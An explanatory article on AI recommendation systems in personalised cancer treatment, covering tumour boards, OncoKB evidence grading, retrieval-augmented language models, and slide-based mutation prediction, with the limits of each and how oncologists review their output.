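# AI recommendations for personalised cancer treatment and their review by oncologists

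## What are these systems, and who decides on a cancer treatment?

AI recommendation systems for cancer treatment are computer programs that use data about one patient's tumour to propose a treatment, or to supply a finding that the choice of treatment depends on. The data may be a gene test, a scan, a microscope slide or years of medical notes. Some programs only match a mutation to a drug, while others draft a complete plan. An oncologist or a panel of specialists then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal before it reaches the patient. This step is called clinician review.

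The patient and the treating oncologist decide on the treatment, usually after a meeting of specialists has advised them. As of October 2026, no AI tool had approval to determine the treatment of a patient with lung cancer, according to *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026), an article in the American Society of Clinical Oncology's *ASCO AI in Oncology*. The medical oncologist, radiation oncologist and surgeon whose talks it covers all held that responsibility stays with the clinician. Software can still contribute to the decision at several points, and a different doctor may check its output at each one.

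### One patient's path to a treatment

*ASCO Breakthrough* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a conference panel that used the case of a 34-year-old woman from Haiphong, Vietnam, to ask where AI could help. She had had rectal bleeding on and off for a year and had lost 5 kg.

The process begins with a biopsy. A doctor removes a small piece of the tumour, and a pathologist examines thin stained slices of it under a microscope. The woman had an adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland cells, in the lowest third of the rectum. On the scans used to check how far the cancer had spread, some of her lymph nodes looked suspicious. Software could first be used at this stage. Daniel Truhn, who runs an AI laboratory at University Hospital Aachen, suggested that it might catch lymph node growth that a radiologist would overlook on an MRI scan, but said most such algorithms are still in research.

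Laboratory tests on the tumour tissue come next. One of them checks mismatch repair, the process by which cells correct copying errors in their DNA. The woman's first pathology report listed it as intact, but a revised report listed it as deficient. This matters because tumours with deficient mismatch repair often respond to immunotherapy, drugs that help the immune system attack the cancer. Truhn pointed to evidence that software can predict microsatellite instability, the genetic trace that deficient repair leaves behind, from an ordinary stained slide. In principle, such a program could have prompted an earlier second look. For many patients with advanced cancer, the laboratory also runs genomic profiling, which sequences many of the tumour's genes in one test to find actionable alterations, meaning genetic changes for which a matching drug or trial exists.

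All of this goes to a tumour board, a meeting of cancer specialists that agrees on a treatment recommendation. By this time the woman also had a single metastasis in her liver. The board considered four options: a transfer to a cancer hospital, surgery close to home, chemotherapy close to home, and immunotherapy. Software may summarise the record before such a meeting or suggest an option during it.

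Last, the oncologist talks with the patient. This woman had already turned down a transfer to a cancer centre in Hanoi because she wanted to stay near her two young children. No scan or gene test shows that preference, which rules out an option that might otherwise seem best.

Clinician review therefore happens at more than one stage. A radiologist or pathologist checks the software's analysis of an image, the board weighs a proposed treatment, and the oncologist is responsible for the treatment order. The later checks depend on the earlier ones, so if a pathologist signs off a wrong mismatch repair result, whether a person or a program produced it, the board and the oncologist will be relying on an error even if their reasoning is sound.

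### What a tumour board does, and what it costs

*Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026) lists the core members of a board as a surgeon, a medical oncologist (who treats with drugs), a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist and a pathologist. Nurses, pharmacists, psychologists, nutritionists and geneticists may join them. Large hospitals run separate boards for different parts of the body, such as the chest or the breast.

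The meetings change treatment. At one Brazilian hospital the board changed the plan in 25.7% of 413 cases, and a weekly chest board in another study changed it in 40% of lung cancer cases. Their effect on survival is harder to establish. In a Scottish comparison of 13,722 women, breast cancer deaths fell by 18% with the introduction of multidisciplinary care. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

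A board's recommendation is advice, and doctors and patients do not always follow it. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, reviewed 85 studies and found that hospitals carried out between 64% and 96% of recommendations. In the most recent studies, the most common reason for not following a recommendation was the patient's preference. Boards often know little about patients' preferences when they meet. In one of the reviewed studies, speakers mentioned non-medical information in fewer than a tenth of cases and other illnesses in half.

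Most of the cost is doctors' time. Before the meeting, someone has to extract the course of the disease, the past treatments and the question at hand from each patient's record. At Stanford, this takes each clinician 15 to 30 minutes per case, according to *VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026). A Swedish study cited by Schweiger and colleagues found that each board took 4.1 hours per physician, including preparation, the meeting and follow-up, and cost €212 per case discussed. According to *Validation of the Measure of Case‐Discussion Complexity*, the burden falls heavily on radiologists and pathologists and limits how often they can attend. Poorly prepared cases have to be discussed again. In one study, incomplete information sent more than a third of cases to a second discussion.

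In *Multidisciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in the Nordic countries*, a survey of hospitals, most respondents said that both the number of cases and the hours had gone up over the past three to five years. Meetings handled from one case to more than 25.

### Molecular tumour boards and the Japanese bottleneck

A molecular tumour board interprets the genetic findings in a tumour and looks for drugs or trials that match them. *Precision Oncology Guided by Genomic Profiling in Breast Cancer* describes the board at the University Hospital Zurich, where medical oncologists, pathologists, bioinformaticians, human geneticists, molecular biologists and organ specialists meet weekly. They review the patient's earlier treatments, general fitness and genomic profile, then consider standard treatments, approved uses of drugs, trial evidence, and which drugs and trials the patient could get. The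 treating physician and the patient make the final decision.

Japan's public insurance pays for genomic profiling only if a molecular tumour board, known there as an expert panel, reviews the result. *Current Clinical Practice of Precision Medicine Using Comprehensive Genomic Profiling Tests* describes the rules as of September 2022. Every panel needed medical oncologists, pathologists, medical geneticists, genetic counsellors, experts in genomic medicine and the treating physicians. Only 45 of the 233 hospitals that offered the test could hold a panel, and the other 188 had to join one of theirs. Japan's *Clinical practice guidance for next-generation sequencing in cancer diagnosis and treatment* had already reported in 2020 that many hospitals had difficulty employing geneticists, genetic counsellors and bioinformaticians full time.

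The panels generally met weekly, and the work around each meeting came to 35 hours of preparation plus 2 hours of further review. Bando, Naito and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective study comparing highly qualified Molecular Tumor Boards with AI-powered software*, give these figures, which go back to a 2022 paper, and a national capacity of about 1,800 cases a month. Spread evenly over 45 hospitals, that makes 40 cases a month for each, or nine or ten a meeting, at roughly four hours of work per case. (This is only a rough sum. The hours come from a survey of the leading hospitals, which probably handle more cases than the average, so the true time per case may be lower.)

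The bottleneck makes patients wait. The laboratory returned results in about three weeks, and the panel took another two to four. Six to eight weeks usually passed between ordering the test and telling the patient the results. Most people who take the test in Japan have used up standard chemotherapy or are about to, so doctors had to choose patients who were likely to stay fit enough for treatment that long. A panel also discusses each patient only once, and Bando and colleagues point out that new drugs and trials can make its advice out of date before anyone acts on it. Japan has since cut the number of required panel members and opened a faster route for cases in which every recommendation rests on the strongest evidence.

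Several developers of oncology software are trying to address this shortage of specialists' time. A program that does the searching and sorting would let the same specialists see more patients. It might also make their advice more consistent, since panels at different hospitals do not always agree on the same case.

### Guidelines, language models, retrieval and agents

Oncologists start from treatment guidelines published by bodies such as the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. The guidelines list the treatments that the evidence supports for each type and stage of cancer. They are less useful when a patient has a rare mutation or has already had every treatment on the list.

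A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text. It answers questions and drafts documents by producing a likely continuation of what the user typed, which does not guarantee that the answer is true or current. Retrieval partly addresses this problem. The software first looks up guidelines, papers or past cases, then passes the relevant extracts to the model with the question. *Precision oncology* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of these techniques, stresses that retrieval brings in new knowledge without retraining the model and that a doctor can trace the answer to its sources. The search can still go wrong. *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports an executive of the medical search company OpenEvidence as saying that its product fails mainly when a poorly framed question brings up the wrong sources.

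An agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools over several steps. One research agent, which the oncologist Arsela Prelaj presented to the panel on the Haiphong case, is built around the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 can search the web, run code and call three other programs. One writes radiology reports, another looks for microsatellite instability on slides, and the third outlines structures on CT scans. Other designs divide the work among several agents. One may read the images while another looks up evidence and a third proposes a regimen. Sometimes a further agent criticises the others' reasoning.

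### Four kinds of product and their use in 2026

Gene-to-drug matching software is the most settled of the four. It looks up each alteration found by genomic profiling in a database of drugs, approvals and trials. In Japan's national system, testing companies send their data in one format to a government-backed centre called C-CAT, as *Genomic landscape of pleural mesothelioma in Japanese patients* describes. C-CAT sends back a standardised report that gives each alteration an evidence level, which grades how well research supports its link to a drug, and lists available drugs and matching trials. The hospital's expert panel then reviews the results, as *Real‐World Data of Comprehensive Cancer Genomic Profiling Tests* recounts. By October 2024, 89,469 patients had been tested, according to *Nationwide Genomic Data Analysis of Japanese Prostate Cancer Patients From C‐CAT Database*. Much of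 this is looking things up in a curated table, so whether it counts as AI is debatable. Newer products do more. QA Commons, from the Japanese company Genomedia, also uses the patient's treatment and family history and produces treatment recommendations, but in December 2024 it was still awaiting a 100-case study and regulatory approval.

Image-based tests use a slide or scan to compute a result that can inform the choice of treatment, and a few have reached the clinic. The ArteraAI Prostate Test combines a digitised biopsy with clinical data to predict, for example, whether a man will benefit from adding a short course of hormone therapy to radiation. The test is included in clinical guidelines, while the other tools described by Cancerworld, a cancer magazine, are at a research or early clinical stage, according to the magazine. In lung cancer, the oncologist Mihaela Aldea named a test for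 the protein TROP2 as perhaps one of the closest to approval. Software measures how the protein is distributed in tumour cells to identify patients who will do better on a particular drug. The result is a predictive marker, whereas a prognostic marker indicates only how the disease is likely to progress, whatever the treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration gave the test a Breakthrough Device designation in April 2025, which speeds up review but is not an approval.

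General chatbots and medical question-answering tools have spread fastest, mostly because a doctor can simply open one. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in early 2026 and found that over 80% used AI at work. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. By OpenEvidence's own count, reported by an executive, nearly 65% of US physicians use its product.

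Oncologists seem to use these tools more for reading than to support clinical decisions. All 25 respondents to a survey in Luxembourg, *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, had used language models, but only five had used them to support clinical decisions. In *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology*, a 2025 survey of 111 specialists in gynaecological cancer, two thirds used ChatGPT professionally, but only 17.1% used it in direct clinical work. Both samples are small, and nine in ten respondents to the second survey worked in Türkiye.

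Some boards consult such tools while they meet. In CancerNetwork's *How Is AI Already Being Used in Blood Cancer Tumor Boards?*, Matthew Matasar of Rutgers Cancer Institute described a case in which doctors preparing a patient for a stem cell transplant had found an early breast cancer. The board wanted to know how a transplant would affect the risk of the cancer returning. Matasar said that two years earlier they would have asked the most senior transplant doctors what they remembered, but now the team runs retrieval tools during the discussion. A chatbot used this way need not produce a formal recommendation, so clinician review may depend entirely on how carefully the people in the room read the answer and its references. ASCO's Guidelines Assistant instead finds the relevant part of a guideline, and the doctor reads the original, as The ASCO Post explains.

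AI agents that draft a whole treatment plan are still at the research stage. Prelaj's laboratory in Milan has built one for immunotherapy using data from 3,000 patients. It produces a structured plan with key findings, guideline evidence, recommended regimens and contraindications, but the work was unpublished in August 2026. *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies*, a 2026 article from ASCO AI in Oncology, describes an agent for blood cancers, also reported in August, that bases its advice on cases. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Tae Hyun Hwang's group has linked four agent systems that start with a patient's slides and end with a "virtual tumor board" of human and AI assessments. Hwang said in the American Association for Cancer Research article *Eye on AI* (2026) that the technology exists but has yet to be tested clinically.

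Agents have come closest to routine use in preparing the tumour board's paperwork. Stanford's chest tumour board uses AI-written case summaries, and *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board* describes how they were developed and monitored. The summaries do not propose a treatment, but they affect what the board knows when it chooses one. In a test of Stanford's newer VISTA Architect system on 1,180 patients, 17,063 of 17,700 extracted facts (96.4%) were rated correct, leaving 637 that were not, or about one for every two patients. The extracted facts included allergies, current drugs and earlier surgery. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* linked Microsoft's agent system to shorter preparation times in a trial at the Mayo Clinic. It also found that specialty-specific content was missing and links to the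 source records were unreliable, and it did not establish that the system was ready for routine use.

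## How does software get from a tumour's genes to a proposed drug?

Genomic profiling produces a long list of differences between a tumour's DNA and a standard human sequence. To propose a drug, software has to find these variants, estimate which of them drive the cancer, grade the evidence that each one predicts a response to some drug, look for approvals and trials that fit the patient, and rank the remaining options. Experts make most of the difficult judgements in advance and store them in a database, which the program applies to each patient. An oncologist who reviews a match therefore mostly checks whether the software linked the patient to the right entry, and seldom reassesses the science behind it.

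### From raw sequence to driver mutations

A sequencing machine reads the tumour's DNA in short fragments. Software lines these up against the standard sequence and marks the places where they differ. It may find a changed letter, a missing or added stretch, extra copies of a gene, or two genes that have fused. It then filters out likely reading errors. If the laboratory has also sequenced a blood sample, the software can separate changes that arose in the tumour from variants the patient was born with.

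Most of the remaining mutations have no bearing on treatment. A single sample can contain thousands of mutations in hundreds of genes, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *A Milestone for Precision Oncology* (2021). Most are passengers, which play no significant part in the tumour's growth, and only a few are drivers, which help the cancer develop or spread. The New York hospital keeps track of cancer mutations in OncoKB, a database that it maintains and other hospitals can license.

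The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined OncoKB's procedures before it recognised part of the database in 2021. The FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for OncoKB* explains that curators first classify a variant's gene when they judge the variant. An oncogene promotes cancer when a mutation activates it, while a tumour suppressor normally restrains growth and does harm when a mutation disables it. Some genes can act as both. The class matters because a mutation that cuts a protein short will probably disable a tumour suppressor but will seldom activate an oncogene.

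The curators then look for experiments that show what the variant does to the protein, and judge whether that effect promotes cancer. They classify the variant as oncogenic, likely neutral or inconclusive. An inconclusive variant is a variant of unknown significance and is not a reason to choose a drug, even if the gene is well known. These judgements can change. In a February release, OncoKB (2026) withdrew its classification of two genes, SERPINB3 and SMARCE1, for lack of evidence. It had listed each as both an oncogene and a tumour suppressor.

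### Grading the evidence

A driver mutation helps in choosing a drug only if it predicts how the tumour will respond. OncoKB grades each combination of mutation, cancer type and drug.

| OncoKB level | Basis for the link between mutation and drug | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The FDA recognises the mutation as a predictive marker for an approved drug in this cancer | Standard treatment |
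| 2 | Professional guidelines recommend using the mutation to choose an approved drug in this cancer | Standard treatment |
| 3A | Clinical studies in this cancer give convincing but not yet standard evidence | Possible clinical trial |
| 3B | The mutation is a standard or experimental marker in another cancer | Possible clinical trial |
| 4 | Laboratory research gives convincing biological evidence | Possible clinical trial |
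| R1 | Standard-of-care evidence shows that the tumour will resist the drug | Avoid the drug |
| R2 | Clinical studies suggest that the tumour will resist the drug | Doubt about the drug |

To assign Level 1, curators read specified parts of the drug's label, mainly those on approved uses and patient selection. For clinical studies, they fill in 52 fields, including how many patients responded, how long they lived and how many had severe side effects. Physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering must approve the level, and a staff member who did not enter the data checks it. A majority of the physicians can be enough, but if they cannot agree, the mutation gets no level. This review takes place before the software receives any patient's data. The FDA's recognition covers the levels that OncoKB gives to mutations in each cancer type, but not the drugs listed beside them.

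OncoKB is one of several such schemes. In 2018, specialists from Europe and North America agreed on another, the European Society for Medical Oncology's *ESCAT*. It runs from tier I, for targets ready for routine use, to tier X, for those that lack evidence. MD Anderson's *Level of Evidence* maps seven schemes onto one another. Two programs that use different schemes can therefore give the same finding different grades, even when they rely on the same facts.

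A high grade means that the evidence is strong, which is not the same as saying that the drug will probably work. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Data show how ESMO's scales and recommendations can guide the optimisation* (2026) describes 111 patients in Barcelona who had tier I or tier II alterations and received matched drugs in early-phase trials. The response rate was 41% in tier I and 32.3% in tier II, a gap that could easily be chance in a group of this size. Even with the best-supported matches, more than half of the patients did not respond. (People in early-phase trials have often used up standard treatment, so the rate may be higher in other patients.)

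### BRAF V600E in melanoma and colorectal cancer

The BRAF gene codes for a protein that passes growth signals inside the cell. In the V600E mutation, the amino acid at position 600 changes from valine (V) to glutamic acid (E), and the protein stays switched on. It keeps activating the next protein in the chain, MEK, and the cell keeps dividing.

In melanoma, doctors usually combine a drug that blocks BRAF with one that blocks MEK. Standard pairs include encorafenib with binimetinib and dabrafenib with trametinib. A simple list of drugs for each mutation can leave this out. For example, a document from the testing company Foundation Medicine, which cites drug labels from 2020, lists encorafenib, binimetinib and dabrafenib under the heading of BRAF inhibitors for melanoma with BRAF V600E. A program using only that list would have no information about which drugs to combine, or that binimetinib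 blocks MEK.

About 10% of metastatic colorectal cancers carry the same BRAF mutation, according to AACR's *Targeted Combination Therapy Approved for BRAF-mutated Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (2026). Blocking BRAF alone does little in these tumours because the cells increase signalling from EGFR, a surface receptor, and start growing again. Doctors therefore add cetuximab, an antibody that blocks EGFR. In February, the FDA (2026) granted traditional approval to encorafenib with cetuximab and fluorouracil-based chemotherapy for this group. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Grants Approval to Encorafenib for BRAF V600E-Mutated Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* gives a median survival of 30.3 months with the combination, compared with 15.1 months in the comparison group.

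A program that applied the melanoma regimen to colorectal cancer would wrongly propose binimetinib and leave out cetuximab, so it needs the type of cancer. It also needs the exact mutation, because the encorafenib label warns that the drug can promote the growth of tumours without a BRAF mutation. The colorectal approval covers only adults with metastatic disease in whom an FDA-authorised test has found the mutation. Age can also affect the choice of drug. For low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, OncoKB's *Data Release v4.16* added tovorafenib to the BRAF V600E entry, which already listed dabrafenib with trametinib, after the FDA approved tovorafenib for children.

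The software also has to be up to date. According to ecancer's *FDA grants traditional approval to encorafenib for metastatic colorectal cancer* (2026), the colorectal combination first received accelerated approval in 2024, for use with the chemotherapy regimen mFOLFOX6. Since February 2026, doctors have been able to use FOLFIRI instead. A database last updated in 2025 would omit that option.

Software has to grade a combination of drugs as a unit, as a second mutation shows. For colorectal cancer with the KRAS G12C mutation, OncoKB's *Data Release v4.18* (2024) gives Level 1 to adagrasib with cetuximab, but R1 to cetuximab alone. A program that stored one grade per drug would either recommend cetuximab alone, which these tumours resist, or rule out an approved combination.

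### Matching to trials and ranking the options

If no approved drug fits, or the patient has already had it, the program looks for clinical trials. This is harder than looking up an approval because trial criteria cover earlier treatments, other illnesses and test results, and the relevant facts may be spread over years of notes. *Reasoning-Guided Retrieval Improves Oncology Trial Eligibility Matching From Clinical Notes*, a study published by the testing company Tempus, points out that language models with retrieval often miss scattered evidence. It proposes an agent that searches the record repeatedly and checks what it finds.

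A system described in a CancerNetwork commentary (2026) uses a language model to read the records and fixed rules to decide whether the patient meets each criterion. Its evaluation covered 157,367 pages, some of them scans or faxes. Guo and colleagues describe the same division of work for scoring ovarian tumours from radiology reports. Accuracy improved when the language model only extracted the features and a fixed algorithm calculated the score.

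The software can rank drugs by evidence level, placing findings from the patient's own type of cancer ahead of findings from other types. Evidence that a tumour will resist a drug should lower that drug's rank or remove it from the list. Because this ranking reflects only the genetic evidence, a Level 1 drug can still be wrong for someone who has already taken it, cannot tolerate it or cannot get it. The software can account for these factors only if it is given the information.

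### Fixed rules and language models with retrieval

Rule-based software gives the same answer every time it receives the same mutation and cancer type, and a reviewer can look up the entry the answer came from. But it needs its input in a fixed format, and someone has to interpret the output for each patient. A language model with retrieval accepts a question in ordinary language and writes an answer tailored to that question, but the answer may misstate the retrieved text or add something that isn't in it.

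Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston tried to combine the strengths of both. They connected a language model to the Molecular Oncology Almanac (Jun, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026, *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*). The Almanac, a database that experts update every month or quarter, lists targeted drugs and the mutations and cancers they are approved for. The model receives the entries relevant to a question and names the approved treatments that fit. The best version was 95% accurate on questions that the team had made up. Without the database, the language model GPT-4o was 85.9% to 89.3% accurate, depending on the complexity of the prompt, according to the institute's own account (Dougherty, *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist’s Assistant*).

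The gain had looked much larger in the 2025 preprint, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, where the model alone reached 54–69% accuracy on 234 drug-marker pairs. Retrieval from unstructured text raised this to 73–85%, and retrieval from a structured database, which has a separate field for each kind of fact, raised it to 91–99%. The benefit of retrieval is hard to estimate because accuracy without it differed by some 20 to 30 points between the two versions. The evidence for structured data looks stronger. Structured data also raised precision, the share of proposed drugs that were correct, from 49.0% to 79.9%. About one proposed drug in five was still wrong, even though accuracy was above 90%, because an answer can contain both a right drug and a wrong one.

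The team then collected about 100 questions from oncologists at Dana-Farber and other Boston-area hospitals. The system answered 93% correctly. When no approved option existed, the model sometimes invented one, which is a problem because these are the patients for whom doctors most want to find something. Helena Jun, who built the system, changed a setting to make the model less creative, and it then reported that it had found no approved option. The questions were about which approved drugs matched a tumour, which is a narrower matter than what a given patient should take. Dana-Farber offers the tool for research only.

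Berman (2025) set a harder test in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, using past cases from the molecular tumour board at University Hospital Tübingen in Germany. The system ran on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023. It searched PubMed, a large index of medical papers, instead of a curated table of drugs. It produced 40 answers, two for each question, and cited sources in every answer.

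Of the references, 17.1% did not exist, and the real ones were often irrelevant. In half of the answers, none of the cited papers mentioned the patient's mutated gene, and board members rated only 13% of the articles as relevant. A reviewer who checked only that each paper existed would have missed most of these problems. The irrelevant citations also suggest that the model based many of its recommendations on what it had learned in training rather than on the papers it cited.

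Board members judged that 32% of the treatments matched the board's own recommendation, another 16% were plausible alternatives, and the remaining 53% made no sense for the patient. When a clinician, rather than a program, wrote the questions, exact matches fell to 25% but plausible alternatives rose to 38%. With so few cases, the drop in exact matches may be due to chance.

Some of the failures came from missing data. One patient had cancer where the oesophagus meets the stomach, with extra copies of ERBB2, the gene for the HER2 protein. The board chose trastuzumab deruxtecan, partly because a tissue stain had shown high HER2 levels and partly because the patient had already received trastuzumab. The model had neither fact and could not have found them in PubMed.

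The gap between the Boston and Tübingen results may not be due only to the curated database, because the models, questions and standards of correctness also differed. A current model would probably invent fewer references than Llama-2-7b-chat did.

Commercial products are now combining the two approaches. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reported in September 2026 that OpenEvidence would build OncoKB into its medical search tool. A doctor who asks about a mutation would see OncoKB's graded entry next to the model's answer, drawn from published papers. The reviewer could then at least check the model's answer against a fixed reference.

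### Outdated entries, uncertain variants and inherited mutations

The rules go out of date quickly. OncoKB publishes a new release about once a month, and in 2025 it added 25 treatments for particular mutations, 15 of them at Level 1, according to its *Data Release v6.1* (2026). A single approval can change an entry. OncoKB's *Data Release v4.12* (2023) moved PTEN mutations in breast cancer from Level 4 to Level 1 and replaced the two experimental drugs listed there with capivasertib plus fulvestrant, which the FDA had just approved. A language model without retrieval can draw only on the approvals in its training data, and retrieval helps only if someone keeps the source current.

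Variants of unknown significance cause errors when software identifies a mutation only by its gene. The Tübingen system searched for the cancer type and gene name, as in "melanoma NRAS", but not the exact mutation. Its query was therefore the same for a known driver mutation and a variant whose effect is unknown. A rule-based program that matches on gene names can also confuse the two. To catch this error, the reviewer needs to see the exact variant and its classification next to the proposed drug.

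Software can also miss inherited mutations. Subtracting the variants in a patient's blood from those in the tumour isolates the changes that arose in the cancer, but it can discard an inherited BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation. Such a mutation can make a patient with pancreatic cancer, for example, eligible for the drug olaparib, and relatives may carry the mutation too. A family history of cancer can suggest that the software missed an inherited mutation.

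Until recently, OncoKB graded only mutations that arise in tumours. OncoKB's *Data Release v6.0* (2025) added 2,649 inherited variants in 109 genes in December 2025, at first without any drugs. In April 2026, *Data Release v7.1* (2026) added 50 drug matches for these variants at Level 1 and seven at Level 2, across 16 tumour types. Hospital software that queries OncoKB automatically will not receive these entries until someone changes the program to use the separate query address for inherited variants. The old address still returns only entries for mutations that arise in tumours, and software that uses it treats every variant it sends as one of them.

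## What can software read from scans and slides that bears on treatment?

Matching a drug to a mutation requires sequencing, which can take two to three weeks and uses up tissue. Almost every patient already has scans and at least one stained slide by then. Software can use these images to measure whether a tumour is shrinking, estimate whether it carries a particular mutation, or predict whether a treatment will help. A radiologist can check the measurement against the scan, but nobody can see a mutation or a future benefit on a slide, so confidence in those two results has to come from studies of other patients.

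### Measuring tumours on CT and MRI

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of cross-sectional images. A program learns to outline tumours from scans on which radiologists drew the outlines by hand. It labels each small element of the stack as tumour or normal tissue. On the patient's next scan, it has to find the same tumours, outline them and compare their sizes with those on the earlier scan. A radiologist then corrects the outlines.

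Drug trials usually judge changes in tumour size by a set of rules called RECIST. The radiologist picks up to five tumours, no more than two in any organ, and adds up their longest diameters (for lymph nodes, the shorter diameter). A fall in this sum of at least 30% from the start of treatment counts as a partial response. A rise of at least 20% and 5 mm from the smallest sum so far counts as progression, and so does a clear new tumour. Most results in between count as stable disease.

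Small measurement errors can change a patient's response category. Suppose two tumours measure 40 and 30 mm before treatment, and 28 and 20 mm two months later. The sum has fallen from 70 to 48 mm, or 31%, which is a partial response. If the software draws each later outline 1 mm too wide, the sum is 50 mm, the fall is 29%, and the patient is classed as having stable disease. If the true sum later rises from 48 to 58 mm, that counts as progression, even though the tumours are still smaller than at the start, and the oncologist may change the drug.

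Software can also measure a tumour's whole volume, which takes too long by hand for every patient. The cut-offs for diameters don't apply to volumes, because a round tumour that loses 30% of its diameter loses about 66% of its volume.

This is the easiest of the three uses to review. The radiologist can see whether the software's outline of a tumour wrongly includes a blood vessel or a patch of collapsed lung. A tumour that the software missed is harder to catch because it has no outline, so the radiologist has to search the scan as if the software had not been used. A correct measurement can still mislead, because some tumours swell under immunotherapy before they shrink.

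### Inferring a mutation from a stained slide

Pathologists routinely stain tumour tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei purple and most other structures pink. Some mutations subtly change how the cells look or are arranged. A program can learn these patterns from slides of tumours that a laboratory has also sequenced.

EAGLE, a model developed mainly at two New York hospitals, estimates whether a lung adenocarcinoma has a mutation in EGFR (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*). Tumours with this mutation often respond to drugs that block the EGFR protein, so doctors usually wait for the result before starting treatment. Memorial Sloan Kettering runs a rapid genetic test that takes about two days. In 1,685 patients, the rapid test found 91.8% of the EGFR mutations that full sequencing found. The test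 also uses tissue, and up to a quarter of samples are unsuitable for sequencing afterwards.

EAGLE needs only the scanned slide. The software cuts the image into small tiles, and a foundation model, a network already trained on a large collection of slides, turns each tile into a list of numbers. Another part of the program gives each tile a weight, called attention, and combines the tiles into one score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained EAGLE on 5,174 slides, using the sequencing result as the right answer for each, without anyone marking where on a slide the mutation showed.

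They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with the mutation scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 1,742 further slides from the same hospital, the AUC was 0.847. It was 0.90 for samples from the original lung tumour but only 0.75 for metastases. On images from elsewhere, the overall AUC was 0.870. The paper reports 1,484 slides in this outside test, but many were read by several scanners and counted two or three times, so there were about 950 different slides.

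From May to August 2024, the team ran EAGLE in a silent trial, scoring new samples as they came in without using the scores to guide care. The trial simulated a workflow in which a very low score counts as negative, a very high score counts as positive, and only patients in between have the rapid test. In 197 samples from original lung tumours, the AUC was 0.890. With the loosest cut-offs, the laboratory could have skipped 43% of the rapid tests, and sequencing would have confirmed 98.4% of the positive results and 96.3% of the negative ones. With the strictest cut-offs, the laboratory could have skipped 18% of the rapid tests, and sequencing would have confirmed 100% of the positive results and 97.1% of the negative ones.

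Those percentages describe EAGLE and the rapid test working together, so EAGLE alone is less accurate than they suggest. They also exclude the metastases, 118 of the 315 samples processed. The gain in speed is clearer, with EAGLE's score ready a median of 44 minutes after the molecular laboratory registered the sample, compared with 49 hours for the rapid test and 18 days for sequencing. It is not yet known whether patients would do better, and Campanella and colleagues call for a trial in which the scores guide care.

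### What a positive result is worth

How far to trust a result depends on how common the mutation is, as well as on the test. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 15% have the mutation, and the software detects 95% of the mutations (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 70% of the patients without one (its specificity).

Of the 150 patients with the mutation, about 143 test positive and 7 test negative. Of the 850 without it, 595 test negative and 255 test positive. So 398 patients test positive, but only 143 of them (36%) have the mutation. Of the 602 who test negative, 595 (99%) do not have it.

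*Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset* reported that 41% of its model's positive results and 95.4% of the negative results were correct, and proposed using the model to rule out an EGFR mutation.

Such a result can help a laboratory decide whom to test first, or which small biopsies to save for sequencing, but it is not enough to choose a drug. If an oncologist gave an EGFR drug to all 398 patients in the example, 255 of them would get a drug aimed at a mutation they don't have. Even when a positive result is correct, different EGFR mutations are treated with different drugs, and EAGLE does not distinguish between them. Campanella and colleagues therefore require sequencing before any such treatment starts.

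How reliable a negative result is also depends on how common the mutation is among the patients tested. If 63% of them have it and the test is as accurate as before, a positive result is right 84% of the time, but about one in nine negative results is wrong.

### Prognostic and predictive markers

Predicting who will benefit from a treatment is harder, because no laboratory report contains the right answer. Prostate cancer is the best-studied case. Doctors often add several months of hormone therapy to radiotherapy to block the male hormones that help the tumour grow. Hormone therapy can cause hot flushes, muscle loss and sexual problems, and most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases. An image could supply a prognostic marker, which indicates how dangerous the cancer is, or a predictive marker, which indicates whether hormone therapy will work. The table gives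 invented figures for each kind.

| Illustrative marker | Group | Metastasis without hormone therapy | Metastasis with hormone therapy | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic only | High score | 20% | 10% | Halved |
| Prognostic only | Low score | 10% | 5% | Halved |
| Predictive only | Positive | 20% | 10% | Halved |
| Predictive only | Negative | 20% | 20% | None |

Statisticians distinguish prognostic from predictive markers by testing for a treatment-by-marker interaction, which compares the treatment's effect in marker-positive and marker-negative patients. With the prognostic marker, hormone therapy halves the risk in both groups, so there is no interaction. With the predictive marker, it halves the risk in one group and leaves it unchanged in the other. A significant benefit in the positive group but not in the negative group does not establish an interaction, because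 the negative group may have been too small to show a benefit.

A prognostic marker can still affect the decision. In the example, hormone therapy prevents ten metastases per 100 men with a high score but only five per 100 with a low score. A man with a low score might reasonably decide that the benefit does not justify the side effects, even though the drug reduces his risk by the same proportion.

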